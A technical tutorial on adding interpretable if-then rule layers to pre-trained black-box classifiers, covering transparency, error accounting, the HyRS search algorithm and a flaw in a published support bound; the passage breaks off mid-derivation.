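# Adding an interpretable rule layer to a pre-trained black-box model

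## What a rule layer around a black box is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A bank might use one to separate loan applicants who are likely to repay from those who are not, and a hospital to separate patients with heart disease from those without it. Engineers usually build a classifier by machine learning. They gather N past examples whose correct category (the true label) they know, and fit a model that reproduces those labels as well as possible. Many accurate classifiers are black boxes, meaning that users can get a prediction but cannot follow how the model produces it. Often the model is too complex to follow, as with a neural network or a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can also be a black box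 because its owner keeps it secret.

A rule layer is a short collection of readable if-then rules placed in front of an existing black box. Each new input is checked against the rules first. If a rule matches, it gives the prediction and the black box is not used. If no rule matches, the black box predicts as it did before. The rules and the black box together form a wrapped model, which researchers mostly call a "hybrid model" or "partially interpretable model". Wang (2018), in *Hybrid Decision Making*, compares the arrangement to a doctor who diagnoses textbook symptoms on the spot and calls in more experienced colleagues for harder cases. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, hypothesize that a complex model can be the most accurate overall without being the most accurate everywhere. In some region of the inputs, a simple rule may do as well, or nearly as well.

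### Rules, support and transparency

A rule consists of one or more conditions joined by "and", plus the label to predict when all of them hold. A rule's support is the number of training examples that satisfy its conditions. Support matters because a rule that fits three examples perfectly may do so by luck, which is unlikely for a rule that fits three hundred.

Rules can form a list, where they have a fixed order and the first match decides the answer, or a set, where they have no order and any match is enough. A stand-alone rule list ends with a default answer for cases that match no rule, and a wrapped model uses the black box in place of that default. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical example that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The rules answer "no" for someone aged 30 or over with no prior crimes,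 "yes" for someone aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes, and "no" for someone aged 30 or over with one to three. Everyone else goes to a random forest.

Write h for the black box, r for the rule layer and Ω for the claimed region, the set of inputs that the rule layer answers itself. The wrapped model f is then

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} r(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega, \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

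*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) gives a general definition with three parts: a complex model, a simple model, and a region where the simple model takes over. The region can be defined in any way, for instance by a threshold on a weighted sum of features. When the simple model r consists of rules, the region Ω is the set of inputs that satisfy at least one of them, so the definition needs only two parts, the black box and the rules. The rules determine both which inputs the layer answers and what it answers. The routing is therefore as readable as the answers, and anyone can check why a given input did or did not reach the black box. Enlarging Ω by adding a rule also requires choosing a label for the inputs that the new rule brings in.

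Transparency, T, is the share of inputs that the rule layer answers:

$$T = \frac{\text{number of examples in } \Omega}{N}.$$

A black box on its own has T = 0 and a fully interpretable model has T = 1. If rules matched 200 of 303 patients, T would be about 0.66. Adding up the supports of the rules and dividing by N can overestimate T, since a patient who satisfies several rules should count only once. The share of known examples in Ω estimates the probability that a new input falls in Ω, which is what a user ultimately cares about.

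Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, use "transparency" more broadly, for how far people can directly understand a model's structure and how it arrives at predictions. Here, T measures only how often the readable part gives the answer. A layer of five hundred long rules could reach T = 1 and still be too complex for anyone to understand, which is why the learning methods also add a penalty for each rule.

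### Three patients

Wang illustrates the idea with a model learned from a heart-disease dataset. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) page defines the codes used in the model. It lists 303 patients, each labeled by whether imaging of the arteries found a major vessel narrowed by more than half. With the codes decoded, Wang's model reads as follows.

| Step | Conditions | Prediction |
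|---|---|---|
| Positive rules (either is enough) | Heart-rate rule: under 35, and maximum heart rate of at least 178 | Heart disease |
| | Cholesterol rule: serum cholesterol of at least 234 mg/dl, and "thal" test result not normal, and at least one major vessel coloured on fluoroscopy (a moving X-ray) | Heart disease |
| Negative rule, if no positive rule matched | Chest-pain rule: over 40, and chest pain type anything but "asymptomatic" | No heart disease |
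| Otherwise | None | Whatever h predicts |

The first of three invented patients is 58 and has chest pain that is not angina, cholesterol of 260, a reversible defect on the thal test and two coloured vessels. The cholesterol rule matches, so the model predicts heart disease. The patient also meets both conditions of the chest-pain rule, which would have predicted no heart disease, but the model checks the positive rules first and never reaches it.

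A 52-year-old with atypical angina has a cholesterol level of 210 and a normal thal result. A rule applies only if the patient meets all its conditions. This patient doesn't meet the age condition of the heart-rate rule or the cholesterol condition of the cholesterol rule, so neither applies. The chest-pain rule does apply, and the prediction is no heart disease.

The last patient is 61 and asymptomatic, with cholesterol of 220 mg/dl, a reversible defect and one coloured vessel. The patient's cholesterol is 14 mg/dl too low for the cholesterol rule, and the chest-pain rule fails because the patient is recorded as "asymptomatic". No rule applies, so h makes the prediction, and neither doctor nor patient learns why. If the patient's cholesterol had been 234 mg/dl, the cholesterol rule would have applied and the prediction would have come with a reason.

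A readable rule can still be medically unsound. The heart-rate rule looks odd as a sign of disease, because a healthy 30-year-old reaches about 190 beats per minute in hard exercise by the usual rule of thumb (220 minus age). The chest-pain rule would predict no disease for a 60-year-old with typical angina unless the cholesterol rule matched first. A cardiologist reading these rules could quickly object to both, but would have a much harder time finding the same patterns if a random forest had learned them.

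### What the method needs and what it leaves alone

Learning the rules requires only the input, the true label, and the black box's prediction for each training example. Wang and Lin stress that even the type of black box can stay unknown. A company that sells a risk score can therefore supply predictions while keeping its model secret, and a hospital that bought the score can build the rule layer without the company's help.

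The method is easy to adopt because it doesn't require retraining or altering h, but the wrapped model keeps every mistake that h makes outside Ω. The black box also has to keep running after the rules are in place, unless T = 1.

The learning procedure uses the true labels as well as h's predictions, so it can find cases where h is wrong and a rule would correct it. With h's predictions alone, it could do no better than imitate h. A rule can also introduce a new error by replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

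The rules need not use the same features as the black box. For medical crowdfunding, Wang trained a neural network on facts known at launch and each campaign's first week of daily activity, but restricted the rules to the launch facts. A fundraiser whose campaign was covered by the rules could therefore get a forecast on the first day. The rules do need features that a reader can understand. Wang cut each numerical feature at four points, which gives the learning procedure a finite set of conditions to combine.

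### How it differs from explaining the black box

The more familiar response to an opaque model is a post-hoc explainer, which explains a prediction after the black box has made it. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME explains a prediction by sampling nearby inputs, getting the black box's prediction for each, and fitting a linear model with few features to those predictions. Features with large coefficients count as important. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) also scores how much each feature contributed.

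Some explainers produce rules. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, 2016) introduced one that explains a single prediction with an if-then rule and guarantees, with high probability, that the rule is precise where it applies. Such a rule can look identical to one in a rule layer, but a rule layer makes the predictions inside Ω itself. If it were removed, h would make those predictions again and some would change, whereas removing an explainer changes no predictions.

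For inputs inside Ω, the matching rule is the entire computation, so it fully explains the decision. It reveals nothing about h, including what h would have predicted for the same input. Wang and Lin state that their model is not an explainer, and they suggest using the two in sequence, first applying rules to the region they can handle and then running an explainer on the rest.

Wang and Lin object to leaving the model unchanged and explaining all its predictions, because two explainers, or one explainer with two settings, can give different explanations of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that some of this inconsistency in LIME comes from the sampling step. Vidal and Ferry's survey of July 2026 still warns that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

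Rudin made the fullest case against explaining black boxes in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019, focusing on high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation worth having separately must be wrong somewhere. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is false, and the people who receive them cannot tell which.

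An explainer can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, an explainer could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule that mentions race, which the model never used. Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows heat maps, meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on, that are nearly the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

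Rudin also describes problems for the people who have to work with such systems. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that with a typing error rate of 1%, more than half of all questionnaires would contain at least one mistake (about 73% if the errors are independent). The score also ignores how serious the current offence is, and a judge cannot see this omission and may not know about it. Adding an explainer leaves staff with two models to troubleshoot.

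Rudin's objection about fidelity seems right when someone presents an explanation as the reason for a decision, for example to a defendant or patient who is owed a reason. It is weaker when engineers use an explainer to debug a model, because a rough guide can still be useful. In the LIME experiments, people without expertise could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better.

### How it differs from replacing the black box

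Rudin recommends replacing the black box with a model that people can read in full. Her main example is a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors; for everyone else it predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and reports never having found a high-stakes application that required a complete black box.

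Wang and Lin start from the opposite experience. They accept that interpretable models sometimes match black boxes but hold that they more often do worse on complicated tasks. They address the case where the best model is a black box and any interpretable substitute would be less accurate. Both sides are generalising from the problems they have worked on. For any particular dataset, the question can be settled fairly easily by training a good interpretable model and comparing it with h. If it does as well, there is little reason to use a rule layer, which would keep part of the process opaque without improving accuracy. A rule layer makes sense when the interpretable model is less accurate than h overall but does about as well in some region of the data.

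Rudin also suggests a possible mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would bar anyone from deploying a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A rule layer in effect applies that test region by region, though Rudin does not propose this. The objections to black boxes still apply in full to everyone outside Ω, including the 61-year-old above.

### Where the idea came from

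Combining two kinds of model is an old idea. In 1996, Kohavi combined decision trees with naive Bayes, another simple classifier. Wang's 2018 preprint added a readable partner for any black box, learned using only labelled examples and the black box's predictions on them. The preprint called the share of inputs that the rules answer "explainability". The conference paper, *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Interpretability with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019), called this share "transparency" and named the method Hybrid Rule Sets. Pan, Wang and Hara built a version with rule lists in 2020, and *Hybrid Predictive Models* (Wang and Lin, 2021) set out a general framework that also allows linear models in place of rules. In 2023, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji placed the approach in a taxonomy as "Post-Black-Box", because the interpretable part is added after the black box. They observed that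 every leading method up to then worked in that order, and built one that trains the rules first. The journal version by Ferry and colleagues appeared in 2024. Work continues under both the "hybrid" and "partial" names. Jabbar Zare and colleagues wrote of "hybrid interpretable models" in May 2026, and *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (November 2026) weighs a model's error against the share of inputs it leaves uncovered.

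## Which inputs the rules should claim

The 61-year-old patient's case went to the black box h because no rule matched it, but an additional rule could have covered it. Each added rule replaces h on a region of inputs. Whether that is an improvement depends mainly on how often the rule and h are each right in that region.

### Counting errors in a region

Take a candidate rule and the n training examples that it would claim from h. Each example belongs to one of four groups.

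| | Black box right | Black box wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right | No change | Correction |
| Rule wrong | New error | No change |

Let c be the number of corrections, e the number of new errors, and w the number of examples that both get wrong. The rule makes e + w errors in the region and h makes c + w, so handing the region to the rule changes the total by

$$(e + w) - (c + w) = e - c.$$

Claiming examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, raises T without changing accuracy. With two categories, these are exactly the examples on which the rule and h agree. With three or more, the two models can also give different wrong answers, in which case claiming the example changes the prediction but not the number of errors.

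The two error totals determine the difference e − c, but not how many predictions change. Suppose a rule is wrong on 28 of 400 examples and h is wrong on 30, so using the rule instead of h reduces the total by two errors. If h also fails on all 28 of the rule's errors, the rule makes two corrections and no new errors. If their errors never coincide, it makes 30 corrections and 28 new errors, and 58 people get a different answer.

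A single rule gives the same label to everyone it claims, so with two categories it adds errors of one kind and corrects errors of the other. A rule that predicts "no heart disease" changes a prediction only where h predicts "heart disease". The change misses a sick patient if h was right and removes a false alarm if h was wrong. Such a rule therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of h's positive predictions in the region it claims are false alarms. If h's positive and negative predictions are each right more than half the time in every region a rule could describe, no rule can correct more errors than it adds.

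The plain count also treats a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad. If the rule corrects 12 false alarms and newly misses 10 patients, it reduces the total number of errors by two. But for a hospital that considers a missed patient five times as bad as a false alarm, the 10 missed patients would count as 50 false alarms, and the rule would do as much net harm as 38 extra false alarms.

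### When one more rule is worth adding

Accuracy is only one of three things at stake, because users also want few rules and high transparency. The usual objective combines all three into one number, which the learning procedure tries to make as small as possible:

$$\frac{\text{errors of the wrapped model}}{N} + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of rules}) - \beta \cdot T.$$

Wang (2019) trained rule sets with this objective in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*. Ferry and colleagues penalize the share of inputs left to the black box, with weight β, instead of rewarding the share T that the rules answer. Since β(1 − T) equals β − βT, the two versions differ by a constant and have the same optimal rules.

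Adding a rule that claims n inputs from h changes the objective by (e − c)/N + λ − βn/N. The rule is worth adding when this is negative, that is, when

$$\beta > \frac{N\lambda + e - c}{n}.$$

The numerator, measured in errors, is a fixed penalty of Nλ for adding the rule plus any net increase in mistakes. Dividing by n gives the average per claimed input, and β is the largest average the user will accept. At β = 0.1, the user accepts one extra error for every ten inputs that move to the rules, before counting the fixed penalty.

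For example, let N = 1,000 and λ = 0.005, so that each rule adds the same penalty as five errors. Three candidate rules claim separate groups of people.

| Rule | Inputs claimed | Rule wrong | Black box wrong | Change in errors | Enters when β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 28 | 30 | −2 | (5 − 2)/400 = 0.0075 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 12 | +8 | (5 + 8)/100 = 0.13 |
| C | 20 | 3 | 14 | −11 | (5 − 11)/20 = −0.3 |

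Rule C enters even at β = 0, where transparency is not rewarded, and gives a wrapped model with T = 0.02 and 11 fewer errors than h alone. Once β passes 0.0075, rule A joins it, T jumps to 0.42 and the wrapped model makes 13 fewer errors than h. The rules then stay the same until β passes 0.13, when adding rule B raises T to 0.52 but leaves only five fewer errors than h. A small change in β can therefore move hundreds of inputs at once. Ferry and colleagues saw such a jump when they ran Wang's method on census data about income, where T went from 0 to 0.5 at around β = 0.01.

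The penalty λ also keeps out rules that rest on a handful of examples. A rule cannot correct more errors than it has inputs, so at β = 0 a rule that claims five inputs or fewer can never correct more errors than its penalty of five. Wang and Lin penalize each condition instead of each rule, and warn that without this penalty the search finds long, very accurate rules with tiny support, which overfit. If rule C had three conditions, each with a penalty of five errors, it would be added only if β exceeded (15 − 11)/20 = 0.2.

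The arithmetic is this simple only when rules don't overlap. A new rule adds no transparency on inputs that another rule already claims, and if it takes them over, its answers replace that rule's answers rather than h's. A rule's values of n, e and c therefore depend on the other rules and on its place among them.

Rewarding transparency can also miss models that a fixed minimum would find. Suppose rule P claims 300 inputs and adds 25 errors, while rule Q claims 200 and adds 19. P enters the model when β reaches 30/300 = 0.10, and Q when β reaches 24/200 = 0.12, so no value of β selects Q without P. But Q alone is the better choice for someone who needs T to be at least 0.2 and otherwise wants as few errors as possible. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven show in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that the resulting loss can approach 25 percentage points on specially constructed data. In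 their experiments, choosing a reward or a fixed limit changed accuracy, averaged over all levels of transparency, by less than 0.3 points. Ferry and colleagues impose a minimum T and keep β so small that it only breaks ties.

### Where the black box is unnecessary and where it is wrong

Rule A belongs in the rule layer because one readable rule does about as well as the black box on 400 people, which makes the black box unnecessary there, or "overkill", as Wang puts it. Rule C belongs because the black box is wrong more often than not in its region, and the rule corrects those errors. Neither reason applies to Rule B, which makes more mistakes than the black box. A user would add it only if they accepted lower accuracy in exchange for transparency.

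In Wang's data on young people exposed to violence, one rule can replace the black box for 78% of the cases without reducing the model's overall accuracy. The rule predicts the negative label for anyone who did not answer "yes" to any of three survey questions about violence and theft among family and friends.

Corrections are most likely to produce large gains when the black box is weak. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) reports that adding rules to a support vector machine raised its accuracy on an autism screening dataset from 72.6% to 94.0%. The benefit for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers was minimal on some datasets. If the black box is already very accurate, most of the claimed region should look like A's.

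The evidence for a region like C's is also more fragile. If the rule and h never fail on the same example there, the rule makes 14 corrections and three new errors. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that favourable to the rule would occur by chance about once in 157 tries. Ferry and colleagues searched pools of 230 to 300 candidate rules, and 300 tries would produce about two such splits by chance. A correction rule with small support should therefore be confirmed on examples that were not used to find it.

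Accuracy gained in one region can also hide accuracy lost in another. All three rules together reach T = 0.52 with five fewer errors than h alone, so the whole 0.52 counts as free transparency, the largest transparency reached without losing accuracy. But there are eight more errors than before among the 100 people in B's region, which the corrections in C's region offset in the total. Free transparency means no loss of accuracy on average, but a particular group may still lose accuracy.

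### Three ways to score a rule

The simplest score is the rule's own accuracy. Rule A is wrong on 7% of its inputs, C on 15% and B on 20%. Requiring an error rate below 10% would keep A and discard C, although C removes more errors than any other rule. It would also keep a rule that is wrong on 5% of a region where h is wrong on only 1%.

Judging a rule by its own accuracy also penalizes it for examples that both it and the black box get wrong, even though claiming those examples adds no errors. Suppose the outcomes of 100 people are as unpredictable as coin tosses. The rule and the black box h will each be wrong about 50 times, so the rule can take over without losing accuracy, and it enters once β exceeds 5/100 = 0.05. A procedure that requires accurate rules will always leave these people to the black box. Claiming them with a rule may benefit them, because anyone can look up how often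 a given rule has been wrong.

Ferry and colleagues observed the damage in a setting where the rules are chosen first and the black box is trained afterwards. They compared rules chosen only for their own accuracy with rules chosen to leave the black box a manageable task. In one pair of models for predicting employment, both with T of about 0.8, the wrapped model was 71.7% accurate with the accuracy-only rules and 73.7% accurate with the alternative. On the inputs left to the black box, its accuracy was 60.4% with the accuracy-only rules and 71.9% with the alternative. The accuracy-only rules had left it the people with identical features but different outcomes, on whom every model must make some mistakes.

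If h had the same error rate everywhere, this problem would disappear, because the most accurate rule would also be the best one relative to h. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, rank rules by each rule's own error rate but use h to decide how many to keep. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* tests a related shortcut. A decision tree sends each input through a series of questions to a leaf, which works like a rule. The shortcut grows the tree without h, then uses h to decide which leaves should answer and which should pass their inputs on. Two more elaborate methods use h's predictions while growing the tree. Across 15 real datasets, the average scores of all the methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The elaborate methods did better on an artificial dataset where h's accuracy was deliberately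 made uneven.

A theorem in the same paper explains the pattern. Let α measure how unevenly h's errors are spread over the regions that a tree could form. If the shortcut starts from the most accurate tree and then chooses the best leaves, it loses at most 12.5 percentage points of accuracy plus α, compared with the best tree built using h from the start. This comparison covers trade-offs that a reward for transparency can reach. If the starting tree alone is wrong on only 5% of inputs, the limit falls to 4.5 points plus α. These limits are far above the differences in the experiments, and a large α makes them useless. Still, they suggest that h's predictions matter more for choosing among regions than for drawing them.

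The objective rewards accuracy relative to h, which is e − c in the accounting above. Its weakness is that it relies on an estimate of h's errors. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* that a black box can look better than it is on the data that trained it. The rules then seem worse than h where h has overfit, so those inputs go to h. If h had been wrong on only four of rule A's 400 inputs in training, instead of the 30 it would get wrong on new data, the threshold for A would rise from 0.0075 to (5 + 28 − 4)/400 = 0.0725.

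Heile and colleagues found that h's test error on the inputs passed to it could be more than ten times the readable trees' test error on the rest. Some gap is natural because the trees keep the easier inputs, but Heile and colleagues consider overfitting a substantial part of the problem. They retrain h, giving more weight to inputs in and near the region it will have to handle. Someone who cannot retrain h can instead choose the rules using examples that were not used to train it.

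A rule's relative accuracy also depends on the version of h. If the vendor released an update that corrected 11 of the 14 errors in rule C's region, C would no longer be more accurate than h there. Its threshold would rise from below zero to 5/20 = 0.25, and the hospital would have to reconsider the rule.

The remaining option is to score a rule by how often it agrees with h. This amounts to keeping e + c small, so it penalises corrections as heavily as new errors. Rule C can agree with h on at most nine of its 20 inputs, and this score would reject it because of the corrections that make it valuable. Rule B could agree with h on up to 92 of 100 inputs while correcting nothing. Heile and colleagues explicitly reject imitating the black box as a goal, and use it only where simple models do badly.

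Agreement is still useful when true labels are missing or arrive years later. A rule that agrees with h on 99% of a region can raise or lower accuracy there by at most one percentage point, whatever the labels are. Agreement is therefore a sensible safety check on a new rule, but a poor way to look for improvements.

No score identifies a single best region for the rules in every case. Ferry and colleagues show four wrapped models that make identical predictions but have different claimed regions. A positive β favours the largest region but does not distinguish between two of equal size. Jabbar Zare and colleagues examined sets of nearly equally accurate wrapped models and found that the same person could receive a rule's answer from one and a black-box answer from another, most often at intermediate transparency. Whether someone gets a reason can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice among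 models that are nearly equal on the usual measures.

### The cost of a readable boundary

The problem of when a model should answer predates rule layers. A classifier with a reject option can refuse to answer at a fixed cost q, where a wrong answer costs 1. Under Chow's rule (1970), it should answer when its probability of being wrong is at most q and refuse otherwise. If sending an envelope to a clerk costs a twentieth as much as misreading the address, a sorting machine should refuse any envelope whose address it has more than a 5% chance of misreading.

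In a wrapped model, refusing means passing the input to h, which may be wrong too. Write p_r(x) and p_h(x) for the probabilities that the rule layer's answer and h's answer are wrong for input x. Suppose a gate could treat every input separately, with no charge for complexity. It would do best to send x to the rule layer whenever

$$p_r(x) < p_h(x) + \beta.$$

If p_h is the same for every input, this is Chow's rule with q = p_h + β. If it varies, the problem becomes learning to defer, in which a model learns when to hand a case to someone else, usually a human expert whose accuracy varies by case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies models run in sequence and proves that, with two models, the best decision depends on the confidence of both. Many systems use only the first model's confidence, which is much like picking rules by their own accuracy. This works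 remarkably well in practice but can be far from the best choice in some settings.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* points out that learning to defer aims to reduce mistakes and that interpretability plays no role in it. Rule layers have a different purpose, so passing an input on to h has a drawback even when h is certain to be right, because the person gets no reason for the prediction.

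The decision itself must also be readable. A rule has to take or leave everyone who meets its conditions, so the comparison applies to averages over its region:

$$\text{rule's error rate} + \frac{N\lambda}{n} < \text{black box's error rate} + \beta.$$

Frost and colleagues call this restriction a major challenge and one of the main ways their work differs from earlier research on classifiers that can abstain.

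Suppose rule B's 100 inputs fall into two groups. On 60 of them, the rule and h are each wrong six times. On the other 40, the rule is wrong 14 times and h six times. At β = 0.1, a free gate would send the 60 to the rule and the 40 to h. The rule layer has to send all 100 to the same place, and since B needs β above 0.13, they all go to h. Sixty people therefore lose a readable answer, even though the rule is as accurate as h for them.

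A better rule's ability to recover this loss depends on where the 60 people are. If one extra condition, such as an age limit, picks them out, a narrower version of B enters once β exceeds 5/60, or about 0.083. If they are scattered in ten pockets of six, each pocket needs its own rule and a β above 5/6, or about 0.83. Few users would accept a β that high, so h would keep all 60 people.

In return, the restriction makes the rules reliable explanations. An unrestricted gate could send two people who meet the same conditions to different models, which could give them different answers. Frost and colleagues want each explanation to be sufficient, meaning that everyone who meets the stated condition receives the same prediction, and they point out that such a gate can break this property.

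## Learning the rules by random local search

Finding the set of rules that scores best on the objective is hard because there are so many sets to compare. For example, 300 candidate rules can form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different sets. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) therefore uses random local search, which starts from one set of rules and tries small random changes, keeping those that improve the score and a few that don't. The method is simple to program and works with any black box, but it is not guaranteed to find the best set.

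### Preparing the candidate rules

A rule joins yes-or-no conditions, so every feature first has to become a set of conditions. Each category of a categorical feature becomes one condition, so the four types of chest pain in the heart-disease data give four conditions. A numerical feature has to be cut into ranges. Pan et al. and Ferry et al. cut at quantiles, so each range holds roughly the same number of examples. Four cuts would turn a cholesterol reading into five conditions, each covering about a fifth of the patients.

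The cuts limit which rules are possible. If the risk of disease rises sharply at a cholesterol level of 250 but the nearest cuts are at 234 and 270, no rule can put its boundary at 250. More cuts would help, but they add conditions, and there are usually many already. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, 14 features in census data became 126 conditions, and 106 features in data on reoffending became 641.

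Those 641 conditions can form 205,120 pairs and almost 44 million triples. FP-Growth, an algorithm that Han and colleagues published in 2000, finds the combinations that hold for at least a chosen number of examples. It uses the fact that adding a condition to a rule can never increase the rule's support, which is the number of examples that satisfy it. Suppose the minimum support is 15 patients, and only 12 are over 60 and have cholesterol of at least 270. Any longer rule that includes both conditions also has a support of at most 12, so the algorithm can skip it.

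FP-Growth first counts how many examples satisfy each condition and drops the conditions that are too rare. It then stores each example as a path through a tree, with the most common conditions first. Examples that share their most common conditions share a branch, and each point on the tree has a count. To find the rules that include a given condition, the algorithm collects the paths that lead to it and counts the other conditions on those paths. It repeats this for every combination that is still frequent enough. The algorithm reads the full dataset only twice because it uses the tree for all later counting.

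The user chooses the minimum support and the maximum length of a rule. Pan and colleagues used rules with exactly two conditions and a minimum support of 5% of the examples. Ferry and colleagues used rules with one or two conditions and a minimum support of 1%, added the negation of each rule, and kept the 300 rules with the largest support.

These settings can exclude useful rules before learning starts. Rule C in the earlier example covers 20 of 1,000 inputs and removes a net 11 errors, but its support of 2% is too low for it to have entered Pan and colleagues' pool. A high minimum support favours broad rules that make the black box unnecessary and tends to exclude narrow rules that correct it.

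### Hybrid Rule Sets

Wang's method, Hybrid Rule Sets (HyRS), learns a set of positive rules and a set of negative rules. The wrapped model checks the positive rules first, as in the heart-disease example. R is the set of all rules in the current model, |R| is the number of rules, and J(R) is the objective, which is still the error rate plus λ|R| minus βT.

The search starts with no rules, so the first model is h alone and J equals its error rate. At each step, HyRS proposes one of three changes with about equal probability: removing a rule to make the model smaller, adding a rule to raise transparency, or trying to repair an error.

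To repair an error, HyRS randomly picks a training example that the current wrapped model gets wrong. The change it proposes depends on where the wrong answer came from. The table illustrates each case with one of the three invented patients, assuming the model got that patient wrong.

| Source of the error | Proposed change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A positive rule | Remove a positive rule that matches | The 58-year-old is healthy. Without the cholesterol rule, the chest-pain rule correctly predicts no heart disease. |
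| A negative rule | Add a positive rule that matches, or remove a negative rule that matches | The 52-year-old has heart disease. A new positive rule would override the chest-pain rule, while removing the chest-pain rule would pass the patient to h. |
| The black box | Add a rule that matches and predicts the right label | The 61-year-old gets a wrong answer from h. A new rule takes over the case. |

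Adding a negative rule would not help the 58-year-old, because the positive rules would still answer first.

A repair can fail, or it can make the model worse overall. Removing the chest-pain rule corrects the prediction for the 52-year-old only if h predicts heart disease, and it also leaves h to classify every other patient whom only that rule covered. HyRS therefore recalculates J over all the training examples before accepting or rejecting the change.

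To choose which rule to add or remove, HyRS sometimes picks the best one by precision, the share of matching examples that a rule gets right, and sometimes picks one at random. Precision doesn't depend on h, so rule A ranks above rule C even though C removes more errors. The repair step partly compensates for this. If h makes 100 errors on the 1,000 examples, C's region holds 2% of the inputs but 14% of those errors, so the search will often pick an example there and look for a rule to fix it.

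HyRS always accepts a change that lowers J. If a change raises J by d, HyRS accepts it with probability

$$e^{-d/\text{temperature}},$$

where the temperature is a number that falls during the search. This is simulated annealing, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 1983 and named after the slow cooling of metal. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from a mediocre set of rules. Replacing one broad rule with two better ones, for example, may first require removing the broad rule, which makes J worse for a while. HyRS remembers the best set it has seen and returns that set at the end.

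Wang and Lin give the temperature at step k of K as C₀^(1 − k/K) in their text but as C₀^(k/K) in their algorithm listing. The listing's formula works if C₀ is below 1. With C₀ = 0.001, the temperature falls from 1 to 0.001, and the chance of accepting an increase of 0.01 in J falls from 99% to about one in 22,000. With the formula in the text, the same C₀ would make the temperature rise. A C₀ above 1 would make it fall, but only to 1, where the search would still accept 99% of such increases. An implementation should therefore use the listing's formula with a small C₀.

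### Bounds on size and transparency

The best value of J found so far limits what the best possible set of rules can look like. Call this value v, and the best possible set R*. Since R* is at least as good as anything found so far, J(R*) ≤ v. Its error rate cannot be below 0 and its transparency cannot be above 1, so J(R*) is at least λ|R*| − β. Together these give a limit on the number of rules:

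$$|R^*| \le \frac{v + \beta}{\lambda}.$$

A similar argument gives a minimum transparency. If R* contains at least one rule, its penalty is at least λ, so λ − βT ≤ v and therefore

$$T \ge \frac{\lambda - v}{\beta}.$$

Suppose h is wrong on 10% of the examples, λ = 0.005 and β = 0.5. At the start v = 0.1, so R* has at most 120 rules. The minimum transparency is negative, so it excludes no rule sets. The search then finds two rules that raise T to 0.8 with an error rate of 12%. Now v = 0.12 + 0.01 − 0.4 = −0.27, so R* has at most 46 rules and the minimum transparency rises to 0.55.

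HyRS uses both bounds to guide the search. When the current set reaches the size limit, the next proposal removes a rule. When transparency is at or below its minimum, HyRS adds a rule instead of performing the repair step. The bounds are loose because they allow for a model with no errors and full transparency at the same time. A limit of 46 rules has little effect when the models Wang reports that lose no accuracy on public datasets have at most five rules. Wang and Lin penalize conditions instead of rules, so their version of the first bound limits the total number of conditions.

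Comparing J with its starting value also limits the loss of accuracy. HyRS starts from h alone and returns the best set it has seen, so the J of the returned model can't be higher than h's error rate. It follows that

$$\text{error rate of the wrapped model} \le \text{error rate of } h + \beta T - \lambda |R|.$$

With β = 0.05, λ = 0.005, T = 0.5 and two rules, the wrapped model can lose at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on the training examples. Wang's 2018 preprint gives a weaker version of this bound for the best possible set of rules. The argument above holds for any set that HyRS returns, however poor the search was, but it does not cover new examples.

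### An error in the published bound on support

Wang and Lin also state a bound on support: every positive rule in R* must have a support of at least Nλ, and every negative rule at least Nλ/(1 − β). They use these values as the minimum supports for FP-Growth, and write that deleting all rules below them cannot exclude the best model. The bound is wrong whenever β is above zero, as a small example can show.

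Suppose there are 100 training examples, with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, so that a positive rule would need a support of at least 10. The black box makes eight errors, and the only candidate is a positive rule that matches exactly those eight examples and classifies them correctly. Adding the rule lowers J from 0.08 to 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.06, so the best model contains a rule with a support of only eight.

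The mistake is in the proof that Wang and Lin print. They remove a rule with support s from the best set and try to show that J must fall if s is small. The penalty falls by λ, and the error rate rises by at most s/N. They then assume that transparency stays the same, because negative rules might match all the inputs that the removed rule had claimed. That is the most favourable case for removing the rule. To show that removal always helps, they needed the least favourable case, in which all s inputs go back to h and T falls by s/N. The full calculation is

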